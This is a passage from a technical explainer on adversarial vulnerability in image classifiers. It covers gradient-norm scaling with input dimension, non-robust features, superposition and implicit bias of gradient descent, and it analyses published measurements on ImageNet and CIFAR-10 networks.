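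Durgule prefers a third measure, the step at which the label first changes, and reports that it clearly separates the two robust networks. This is hard to reconcile with their accuracies, because at a budget of 0.1 they keep about 85% and 89% of their correct labels even under the stronger test. On both networks, most images should therefore reach the last step with their labels unchanged. The measure does distinguish the naturally trained network from both robust ones.

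These results come from one dataset and a network with only about 50,000 weights. Durgule trained with three random seeds but does not report how much the accuracies varied between them, and did not use AutoAttack. The exact percentages may differ for larger networks, but a curve at one budget would still be insufficient, because adversarial training at 0.1 does not directly constrain the loss at 0.2.

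The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was robust up to its training budget of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after. A loss curve that stopped at 0.3 would have shown no sign of this drop. Inspecting the weights, they found that the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel value below a threshold, so an attack on a dark pixel has no effect unless it lifts the pixel above that threshold. If the threshold were 0.35, for example, a black pixel raised by 0.3 would still produce zero, but one raised by 0.4 would not. Since most of an MNIST image is black, a slightly larger budget can let the attack affect many more pixels at once, which probably accounts for much of the sudden drop.

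## Why does the loss of a naturally trained network climb so steeply?

The naturally trained Swin-B misclassifies every ImageNet photograph under an attack that changes each pixel value by at most one level out of 255. Each change alone has little effect on the loss, but a photograph has 150,528 pixel values, and an attack can choose the changes so that they all raise the loss.

### Adding up the effects

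Write g for the input gradient at the clean image. In the linear approximation, a perturbation δ raises the loss by g·δ. Under an L∞ budget every pixel value has its own allowance, so the FGSM perturbation reaches the largest possible contribution from all of them at once:

max of g·δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, = ε‖g‖₁

Other budgets lead to other norms of the gradient. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation points along g and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. Under an L1 budget, the best perturbation changes only the pixel value with the largest derivative and raises the loss by ε‖g‖∞. In each case, the norm of g is the dual of the norm that limits δ. Lemma 2 of *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that, to first order, an attack with Lp norm at most ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p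 + 1/q = 1. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) uses the same rule to match a gradient penalty to the attack it is meant to resist.

### The numbers for ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues computed the L1 gradient norm on 10,000 clean validation images for six public networks. They also averaged it separately over the images that withstood a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255 and those that did not. The last column of the table multiplies the overall average by 4/255, which gives the linear estimate of the rise in loss. (Swin-L is a larger version of Swin-B.)

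| Network | Training | Accuracy under PGD-10 (%) | Average L1 norm | Norm where attack fails | Norm where attack succeeds | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Natural | 0.25 | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 | 47 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 39.98 | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 | 0.89 |
| Swin-B | Natural | 2.77 | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 | 61 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 59.25 | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 | 0.59 |
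| Swin-L | Natural | 2.07 | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 | 38 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 61.33 | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 | 0.53 |

These estimates assume that the gradients are taken with respect to raw pixel values between 0 and 1. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not state the scale, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Their training penalty divides ε by 0.225, which makes sense only if the gradients are taken with respect to normalized inputs. But THU-ML's *Source code for ares.utils.adv*, which seems to belong to the library behind their training recipe, converts normalized images back to the 0–1 scale before it sets the perturbation range.

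If the norms in the table refer to normalized inputs, every estimate should be 4.4 times larger, or 271 for the natural Swin-B and 2.6 for the adversarially trained one. A rise of 2.6 divides the probability of the true class by about 14. That is hard to reconcile with a network that keeps 77% of its correct answers under PGD-10, especially since its gradient norm grows along the path, which should raise the loss further. If the norms refer to raw pixel values, the rise is 0.59, which divides the probability by only 1.8 and fits much better. Raw pixel values are therefore more likely, though this does not prove it, because an average can hide wide variation. The ratio between the two Swin-B networks is 104 on either scale.

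For the natural Swin-B, a norm of 3,892 spread over 150,528 pixel values gives an average absolute derivative of 0.026. Changing one pixel value with that derivative by 4/255 would raise the loss by only about 0.0004, but changing all 150,528 by that amount, each in the direction that increases the loss, would raise it by 61.

Random noise of the same size would change the loss very little. On a sample of 3,200 images, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found an average L2 gradient norm of 28.7 for natural training and 0.31 for adversarial training. A perturbation with random signs typically changes the loss by about ε times this norm. At ε = 4/255, that is 0.45 in the natural network and 0.005 in the robust one, if these norms are on the same scale as the L1 norms. In both networks, the attack direction is more than 100 times as steep as a typical random direction. Adversarial training shrinks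 the gradient in every direction but hardly changes this ratio.

Within each robust network, the images that fail have much larger gradients than the images that survive. For the adversarially trained Swin-B, the linear estimate is 1.2 for the first group and 0.17 for the second. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the gradient norm predicts which images an attack will break. The weighted average of the two groups equals the overall average, so the "succeeds" group must include the 23% of images that the network gets wrong before any attack. They make up more than half of that group. Much of the difference may therefore come from these images, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found to have large gradients in this network.

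### Why the estimate of 61 is not a forecast

A rise of 61 would leave the true class with a probability below 10⁻²⁶. That figure comes from the linear formula, which assumes that all 150,528 derivatives keep the same sign and size over the whole path. If the derivative for a pixel value changes sign partway, moving that value further in the same direction lowers the loss and cancels some of the rise.

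The estimate also averages over very different images. Across the 3,200 images, the natural network's L2 gradient norm had a standard deviation of 93.8, more than three times its mean. On the five photographs in the poster by Rodriguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the natural ResNet-50 has L1 gradient norms of 64, 80, 148, 373 and 1,912, all below its average of 3,013. The corresponding estimates range from 1 to 30.

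The formula both overestimates and underestimates the rise in loss for images that withstood PGD-10. The natural Swin-B had 277 such images, with an average norm of 546, which gives an estimated rise of 8.6. That would push the loss above 6.9, which guarantees a wrong answer, yet the network still classified all 277 correctly under PGD. The natural ResNet-50 had 25 such images, with an average norm of 0.030 and an estimated rise of 0.0005. That suggests they were very safe, but AutoAttack reduced this network's accuracy to zero. The loss gradient is almost zero at an image the network classifies with extreme confidence, even if its scores change sharply nearby.

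The linear estimate needs to hold over only the first ninth of the path to 4/255 to account for a loss worse than random guessing. A gradient L1 norm of 3,892 allows the loss to rise by about 15 per pixel level, so even a loss that starts at zero would pass 6.9, the loss from random guessing, before the budget reached half a level. The clean gradient cannot determine how high the loss climbs after that.

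### Why more pixels can mean a larger gradient

An average derivative of 0.026 is far too large for an input of this size. The L1 norm is d times the average absolute derivative, so it stays constant as images get larger only if the derivatives shrink in proportion to 1/d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that in a network set up in the usual way, they shrink only in proportion to 1/√d.

Their illustration is a single neuron connected directly to all d pixels, with its output standing in for the loss. Before training, programmers normally draw the weights at random with mean zero and variance 1/d. This keeps the output at a reasonable size for any number of inputs, because the output is a sum of d terms, and if each has a variance of about 1/d, the sum has a variance of about 1. The derivative with respect to each input is its weight, which has a typical size of 1/√d. The L1 norm of the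 gradient is therefore about d × 1/√d = √d.

If the weights follow a normal distribution and the inputs are normalized so that a budget of 4/255 becomes 0.07, the worst perturbation moves the output by about 3 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and by about 22 at ImageNet size. The output itself is normally around 1. A perturbation with random signs moves it by about 0.07 at either size.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues present this as a correction to Goodfellow and colleagues, who had treated the typical weight as fixed and so predicted that the damage grows in proportion to d. In practice, the typical weight falls as the number of inputs grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also show that the √d growth does not depend on measuring attacks in the L∞ norm. An L2 budget has to grow like √d to change each pixel value by the same typical amount in a larger image. The L2 gradient norm of the neuron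 stays near 1, so the product of the budget and the gradient norm also grows like √d.

The theorem extends this to deep ReLU networks at initialization. The derivative of a class score with respect to one pixel value is a sum over all the paths through the network from that pixel to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU along it is off. In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units, h paths lead from each pixel value to the score. With standard initialization, the expected square of one path's contribution is about (1/d) × (1/h). Because the weights are independent, the contributions are uncorrelated on average, so their expected squares add up to h × (1/d) × (1/h) = 1/d. Each further layer multiplies the number of paths by its width and divides the expected square of each contribution by the same factor, which leaves the sum unchanged.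 The derivative therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, regardless of the network's depth or width.

The proof assumes that weights are independent between layers and that each ReLU switches off half its inputs regardless of the weights. It covers fully connected and convolutional networks, but not networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also prove that average pooling is an exception. It averages neighbouring values using fixed weights of 1/n for n inputs, smaller than the usual 1/√n, and so dampens the gradient. They trained 20 networks of each type on CIFAR-10, and those with average pooling were more robust than the others, but less so than the theorem implied. Training had made their gradients about ten times larger than at initialization.

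Making all the initial weights smaller would not be a practical remedy, because in a deep network the signal would fade from layer to layer and make training impossible.

### What happens during training

Training destroys the independence required for the proof, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The average L1 gradient norm on test images and vulnerability (the share of images whose predicted class an attack can change) both grew in proportion to √d. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size.

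Copying pixels adds no information, so a network could average the copies and then do exactly what it would do with the small picture. With n copies of each pixel, there would be n times as many derivatives, each n times smaller, so the L1 norm would be unchanged. A solution without the √d growth therefore exists at every size, but ordinary training does not find it. Adversarial training with PGD comes close to finding it. As the strength of that training increased, the dependence on size weakened and then disappeared, though accuracy had begun to fall by then.

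Vulnerability also increased with image size in real high-resolution photographs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues merged ImageNet classes into a 12-class set of about 80,000 images, 256 pixels per side, and made smaller versions. But the extra pixels in these photographs do carry information, and PGD training achieved a better balance of accuracy and robustness on the large images than on the smaller ones. Shrinking the images is therefore a poor substitute for training the network to ignore irrelevant changes.

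Gradients can also grow because training goes on too long. On the CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 256 pixels, with little or no adversarial training, the cross-entropy on test images reached its minimum after 40 to 50 epochs and then rose sharply, while the test error kept falling. The gradient norm and vulnerability rose along with the cross-entropy. Growing confidence could explain part of this, since larger scores raise the loss on each remaining mistake and make it steeper nearby. But confidence alone does not affect vulnerability, which counts changed labels, so it is unlikely to explain all of the increase. Stopping training when the test cross-entropy was lowest made the network considerably more robust but slightly less accurate.

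On training images, however, the average L1 norm of the gradients fell steadily after about 50 epochs and became independent of image size, even without any regularization. On test images it rose and kept its √d dependence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at initialization. Part of the gap may have a simpler cause. The loss gradient is a sum over the wrong classes. Each term is the difference between the gradients of that class's score and the true class's score, weighted by the probability the network gives the wrong class. When a network has fitted a training image almost perfectly, those probabilities are close to zero, so the loss gradient almost vanishes even if the scores are still very sensitive to changes in the image. The network misclassifies or is unsure about more of the test images,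 and for those the weights are large. We can't tell these two explanations apart from the loss gradient alone. Under either one, a network's small gradients on its training images don't reliably indicate how steeply the loss will rise from a new photograph.

### How well the first-order account predicts damage

The best evidence for this account comes from comparing many networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, using various gradient penalties and forms of adversarial training at many strengths. When they plotted each network's vulnerability against its average gradient norm, the points fell almost on a single curve, so networks with equal norms were about equally vulnerable regardless of how they had been trained. Switching to single-step attacks, L2 attacks or a search for the nearest decision boundary changed the level of measured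 vulnerability but hardly affected its relation to the gradient norm.

The correlation between small gradients and robustness could have another cause, such as a property that produces both. That is less likely because the ImageNet network trained with gradient norm regularization became robust, although its training only penalized gradients on clean images and never used an attack.

However, the CIFAR-10 comparison used a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 levels out of 255, about a third of the ImageNet budget. A linear approximation tends to be more accurate over such a short distance, but it can be far off even at much smaller budgets. In the experiments with enlarged pictures, the budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth of one level. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues divided the measured rise in loss by the budget to get the average slope between the clean and the attacked image.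 This slope was about twice the gradient norm at the clean image. The gradient norm therefore predicted only about half of the rise in loss, although it did track how the rise varied between networks.

Whether the clean gradient underestimates or overestimates the rise in loss depends on the distance. Over a fifth of a level, it gave too low an estimate because the slope increased along the way. Over four levels in a natural ImageNet network, the estimate of 61 is probably too high, because few of the derivatives are likely to keep their signs over that distance. For adversarially trained networks, the estimate of around 0.6 is more likely to be too low, since their gradient norms grow substantially along the path.

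Another limitation is that the point where the label changes depends on the margin at the clean image as well as the steepness of the loss. A bound by Hein and Andriushchenko, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues restate, combines the two. For each wrong class, it divides the true class's lead at the clean image by the largest gradient norm of the difference between the two scores anywhere in the image's neighbourhood. The smallest of these ratios is a distance within which no perturbation can change the label. The gradient at the clean image alone cannot provide this guarantee. The bound also avoids the scaling problem, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the lead and the gradient by ten and leaves their ratio unchanged.

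The dimension claim has less support than the link between gradients and damage. The experiments after training used small convolutional networks, and the later ImageNet measurements test the claim only indirectly, because they do not vary the image size for a fixed architecture. The ImageNet measurements also bear on the related claim that architecture matters little. The average norms of the three natural networks are within a factor of 1.6 of one another, although ResNet-50 and the Swin models all have residual connections, which the theorem excludes.

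In the same measurements, adversarial training lowers the average gradient norm by 98% to 99% in all three architectures, with the image size unchanged. It also lowers Swin-B's clean accuracy by eight percentage points. The number of pixels explains how tiny derivatives can add up to a steep slope, but not why natural training produces much larger derivatives than adversarial training does. That depends on which features of an image the network learns to use.

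## What in standard training produces such steep directions?

Natural training does nothing to prevent steep directions, because its objective doesn't measure how the loss changes around each image. But this alone doesn't explain why they appear so reliably. Some researchers look for the cause in the images, others in the way a network stores what it has learned, and others in gradient descent.

### Predictive but fragile patterns

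*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain patterns that help identify the class but mean nothing to people. Networks come to rely on these patterns because using them lowers the loss as effectively as using ears or tails does.

For two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature in their sense is any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

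average of y·f(x) > 0

It is non-robust if, in spite of this, an attacker can reverse the correlation:

average of [ min over δ within the budget of y·f(x + δ) ] < 0

A network has to amplify a faint pattern to use it, and the amplification makes the loss steep. Suppose cats and dogs differ by a pattern of one level (1/255) in each pixel value, and adding this pattern to an image shifts the network's margin by 7. The L1 norm of the margin's gradient must then reach at least 7 × 255 = 1,785 somewhere between the original image and the altered one. These numbers are invented, but the loss gradients that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured in natural networks have norms in the same range.

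The main evidence is a training experiment with labels that look wrong. Ilyas and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 training image a target class and used PGD to change the image until a naturally trained ResNet-50 assigned it to that class. The L2 budget was 0.5, or about 2.3 levels per pixel value if spread evenly, so a dog still looked like a dog. They labelled the changed picture with the target class, trained a new network on such pictures alone, and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. They did the same for Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of the ImageNet classes into nine groups. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test images (in percent):

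| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Attacked, random target as label | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Attacked, next class on the list as label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

In the last row, everything a person can see in the training pictures points to the wrong class. A network that learned only that would get almost every test image wrong, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from what the attack added. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the attacks on an adversarially trained network instead, accuracy on the next-class version was only 5.8%.

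They also tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each training image, they took another picture at random and altered it until the last feature layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the training image. A network trained naturally on the altered pictures had 85.40% accuracy on clean images and 48.20% under an L2 attack of size 0.25. Natural training on the original images gave 95.25% and 4.49%, and adversarial training gave 90.83% and 82.48%. Changing the images therefore closed more than half of the gap in robust accuracy between natural and adversarial training at this attack size, even though the new network was trained without attacks. At size 0.5, it closed about 31% of the gap.

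### Replies to the mislabelling experiment

The random-label result may be partly due to visible features. An attack towards "cat" can make any picture slightly more cat-like in ways a person could in principle see, and random labels don't counteract that faint resemblance. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the random-label pictures using only ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, which makes the leak more serious. The same method gave 6.81% on the next-class pictures, below the 10% expected from guessing, so the leak doesn't undermine that version of the experiment.

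A more basic objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) changed the attack so that it fooled one ResNet-18 while ten others, trained separately, kept giving the right answer. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, it succeeded 98.6% of the time, against 99.6% for PGD. But only 0.8% of its examples fooled a newly trained network into the same wrong class, against 52.1% for PGD. A network trained on the new attack's examples, each labelled as the next class, classified 2.5% of the ordinary test images correctly.

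When Nakkiran repeated the original experiment with ordinary PGD, the result was also weaker. The new network's predictions matched the true labels on 23.7% of the test images and the shifted labels on 40.4%, so it had learned more from the visible content than from the hidden patterns. With an L2 attack, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. How strongly a network prefers fragile patterns seems to depend on the attack used to add them.

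In another of Nakkiran's examples, the data have no fragile direction. Every image is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (+1), apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images. The network was still robust after one epoch, but once it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels forced it to become steep. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly found that stopping training early makes a network less vulnerable.

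In a reply published with Nakkiran's article, the original team accepts that such bugs exist and says it never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction and treats "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights, as a separate class of attack. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions the boundary between robust and non-robust features, and argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with robust ones.

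The loss curves in earlier sections come from ordinary PGD, whose examples often transfer to other networks. Predictive patterns that networks share therefore likely account for much of the curves' steepness, though probably not all of it.

### More features than dimensions

The second explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with n units can keep n features separate by giving each one its own perpendicular direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that store more than n features along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The overlap makes the features interfere with one another.

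Three features in a layer with two units show how it works. The network can place them 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer's state is h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The next layer reads feature 1 by taking the dot product with v₁:

v₁·h = a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

The last two terms are interference. They do little harm if an image rarely contains more than one of the features. When only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is −0.5, and a ReLU turns that into zero.

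An attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary images lack, so many small changes in a hidden layer again add up to a large one. Say feature 1 has strength 0.5 and the attacker can change every feature's strength by 0.1. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the reading for feature 1 drops to 0.4 at worst. With three features evenly spaced in the plane, the attacker can lower the reading to 0.3 by weakening feature 1 and strengthening the other two. With seven evenly spaced features, the reading can fall to about 0.05.

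### Superposition in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each feature is rarely present, so they could control superposition by changing how often features occurred. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. It dipped where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, which suggests that the arrangement matters as well as the number.

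They then reversed the experiment and found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. Average interference was about twice as high in the non-robust networks as in the robust ones. The robust networks were often even less vulnerable than their remaining superposition would suggest.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025, used a classification task with a known rule, so they could check that an attack had not changed the true class. Their network is linear. An encoder W_e compresses the input x into a few dimensions, and a vector w for each class reads off its score. The L2 perturbation that most favours class b over class a is then

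δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a)

The attacks that PGD found had a cosine similarity with this direction of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is largely expected, because in a linear network the gradient of the score difference is the same at every input and equals the right-hand side of the formula, so a gradient attack would almost have to move in this direction.

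In other toy experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their input features differently when those features occurred independently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When pairs of features tended to occur together, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. When a correlation pattern covered all the features, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, so that superposition wasn't needed, they found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts.

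*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this work with non-robust features. Elimadi used the 100-feature reconstruction model, with 30 strong features (multiplied by 6) to represent robust ones and 70 weak features (multiplied by 0.2) to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while natural training removed none at two of those levels. On this account, robust training reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to store.

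The link between the two explanations is plausible, but the set-up of this test nearly guarantees the result. The attack's budget was a tenth of the average input length, and the strong features determine most of that length. By a rough calculation, the budget was more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take, so an attack could overwrite such a feature completely. The network also had no labels to predict, so the weak features were not useful for any classification.

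### Superposition in real classifiers

Nobody can directly count the features in a real image classifier, so the evidence from real classifiers is indirect. Gorton and Lewis took public ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with L2 attack budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They fitted sparse autoencoders to each one. These are small auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. For a given number of active features, the reconstruction error was smaller for more robust classifiers. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they can think of no other cause. Another possible cause is that a robust network's activity varies along fewer directions, which would make it easier to rebuild regardless of how the features overlap.

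They also counted active features under attack. In the last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. A stronger attack thus activates many features that the clean image does not, as the interference account predicts. But a confident mistake might also activate more features for reasons other than interference.

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on four sets of small images, adding a narrow layer before the class scores to force the class vectors to overlap. For each successful attack, they compared its effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, so the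 account works best for networks too inaccurate to be useful. On CIFAR-100 the correlation fell less, from 0.61 to 0.34.

Heavy weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As Stevinson and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the number of dimensions carrying most of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This at least shows that overlap can arise in an ordinary architecture.

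They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but don't claim that it is necessary. Nakkiran's black and white images suggest that it isn't, because they give a network only one real feature to store. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the pattern in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern could be robust or fragile depending on what it overlaps with inside the network. The experiment with altered training images fits both explanations, since images with fewer useful patterns also give the network less to store.

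### Where gradient descent ends up

Even when the data offer a robust solution and the network has room for it, training can settle elsewhere. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. They assume the following:

- Training uses the logistic or exponential loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and at some point classifies every training example correctly.
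- The m training examples are vectors of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another, which limits m to about d at most.
- Each class makes up at least a fixed share of the examples.

An earlier theorem, by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, describes where such training leads. The weights grow without limit, but their direction settles on a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

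minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here N is the network's output. Vardi and colleagues prove that for every such solution, a single perturbation of length on the order of √(d/m), added or subtracted according to the class, flips the network's answer on all the training examples. Yet some networks of the same kind, if wide enough, keep their answers under every perturbation much shorter than √d.

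Their example shows why small weights and robustness can conflict. There are d training examples, half in each class. Each has a single non-zero coordinate, of size √d, in a different position. One network has a neuron for each example, with weights 2xᵢ/d and a bias of −1. On each training example, one neuron is active and the others are far below their thresholds. The second network has weights xᵢ/d and no bias. It gives the same outputs on the training examples with smaller weights, so minimizing the weights selects it over the first. But its inactive neurons are exactly at their thresholds, so an attacker can slightly activate all the neurons of the opposite class at once. With d = 3,072, fooling the first network takes a perturbation of length at least 27.7, while a length of 2.8 is enough for the second and does not change as d grows.

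In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the theorem from training examples to new ones. Their data form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d. The random spread within a cluster is at most 1 per coordinate, k cannot be too large, and the training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples. Under these assumptions, the trained network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but a single perturbation of length about √(d/k) flips nearly all of its answers. This holds for any number of neurons. They also construct a network that is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

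The trained network goes wrong by combining the clusters. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that ordinary gradient descent from small initial weights makes each neuron's weights approach an average of cluster centres. An attacker can then push against all the clusters in that average at once. When they gave every cluster its own label, the network learned the clusters separately and reached the best possible robustness. Naturally trained ImageNet networks are still extremely fragile despite having 1,000 labels, so finer labels are evidently not a complete fix, although each class may itself contain many clusters.

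These theorems conflict with the first explanation less than they seem to. The average over clusters predicts the class and a small perturbation reverses it, so it is a useful, non-robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. The theorems also show that training can produce a classifier that relies on such a feature even when clearer ones are available.

These results cover only two-layer networks, idealized data and L2 attacks, so they remain far from a Swin-B on photographs. In experiments, however, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation works with many more training examples than the theorem allows, and that widths from 100 to 8,000 gave almost the same result. The outcome also depends on the activation function. According to Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Min and Vidal proved that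 gradient flow finds robust solutions on clustered data if the network uses a polynomial version of the ReLU. Smorodinsky and colleagues studied a network with two neurons and two training examples, where gradient descent converges to the most robust boundary. But the remaining gap shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps, so halving the gap left after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps in total.

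### Existence and size

Non-robust features explain why steep directions exist but not, in general, how steep they are. Ilyas and colleagues derive a size in one artificial case, where each class follows a normal distribution and the attacker pays a price C for distance. If σᵢ is the variance of the data in direction i, the loss rises by

Σᵢ [ (Cσᵢ / (Cσᵢ − 1))² − 1 ]

A direction with Cσᵢ = 10 adds 0.23, and one with Cσᵢ = 1.1 adds 120, so the directions in which the data vary least contribute the most. However, this loss measures how well a normal distribution fits the data, and the result does not apply to the cross-entropy of an image classifier.

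Superposition predicts the direction of an attack better than it predicts how much the loss will rise. In toy models, vulnerability varies with the number of features per dimension, but Gorton and Lewis say they cannot quantify superposition's contribution in real models.

The theorems come closest to predicting how much the gradients differ in size. In the setting of Frei and colleagues, with k clusters, the robust network's output has a gradient of length about 1/√d. A linear classifier that combines all the clusters has a gradient of about √(k/d), which is √k times as large. For Swin-B, the L2 gradient norms after natural and adversarial training differ by a factor of about 93, which would correspond to some 8,600 clusters. This comparison is rough because the theorem leaves out constants and the measured gradients also depend on the networks' confidence.

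Even the theorems predict a distance, not a loss. If an attack moves the output from s to −s, the logistic loss rises by exactly s. Longer training increases s by enlarging the weights, but it hardly changes the perturbation needed to flip the answer once the direction of the weights has settled. None of the three explanations determines s, so none predicts how far above 6.9 the loss of a naturally trained ImageNet network will rise.

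## Why does the gradient itself grow along the path?

In the ImageNet measurements, the gradient norm of both robust networks rose along with the loss. Some of that increase in the gradient norm would occur even if the class scores changed linearly along the path, because the cross-entropy loss is a curved function of the scores.

### Two classes and a straight line

With two classes and a margin of m, the true class has probability σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where σ is the logistic function. Suppose the margin falls steadily along the attack path, from m₀ at the clean image (t = 0) to m₀ − k at the attacked image (t = 1):

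m(t) = m₀ − kt

The loss and its first two derivatives with respect to t are then

L = ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

L′ = k σ(−m)

L″ = k² σ(m) σ(−m)

The factor σ(−m) is the probability of the wrong class. At a confidently classified image it is small, so the loss has only a small fraction of the slope k that it will eventually reach. This probability also equals 1 − e⁻ᴸ, so the loss alone determines the slope:

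L′ = k(1 − e⁻ᴸ)

The loss and its slope therefore rise together. While the loss is small, the slope is about kL and the loss grows exponentially. When the loss reaches 3, the slope is 95% of k, and from there the loss rises almost linearly. The input gradient grows by the same factor as the slope, because its magnitude is σ(−m) times that of the margin's gradient, which is constant here.

Let m₀ = 3, so that the true class starts with a probability of 95% and the loss starts at 0.049. If k = 3, the path ends exactly at the decision boundary. If k = 30, it crosses the boundary after a tenth of its length. The last two columns extrapolate from the clean image, first with the slope alone (the tangent) and then with the slope and the second derivative (the quadratic):

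| k | Slope at start | Slope at end | True loss at end | Tangent | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.5 | 0.693 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 1.42 | 30 | 27 | 1.47 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 4.74 | 100 | 97 | 4.79 | 231 |

For k = 3, the slope grows about tenfold even though the scores are linear. The tangent underestimates the rise by more than half in every row. The quadratic is too low in the first two rows and far too high in the third, because it grows with k² while the true loss grows only with k. Near k = 39 it is right by coincidence. The quadratic holds the second derivative constant, but the true one rises to 5.5 times its starting value at the decision boundary and then falls to zero.

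The normalized curvature along the path, L″/L′, is the relative growth rate of the slope. It equals k σ(m), which is proportional to the probability of the true class, so it falls as the attack succeeds, from 2.9 to 1.5 for k = 3 and from 28.6 to almost zero for k = 30. Srinivas and colleagues prove more generally that if C is the highest normalized curvature within a distance r, the gradient norm can grow by a factor of at most eʳᶜ over that distance. In the example, this upper bound is a factor of 17 for k = 3, and the slope actually grows 10.5-fold. For k = 30, the bound is a factor of 2.6 trillion, but the slope grows only 21-fold because it can never exceed k.

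Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured a spike in normalized curvature just outside the clean image in models trained with gradient norm regularization. With two classes whose scores change linearly along the path, the cross-entropy cannot produce such a spike, so it would have to come from the network's nonlinearity. This inference is weaker with 1,000 classes.

### The two parts of the Hessian

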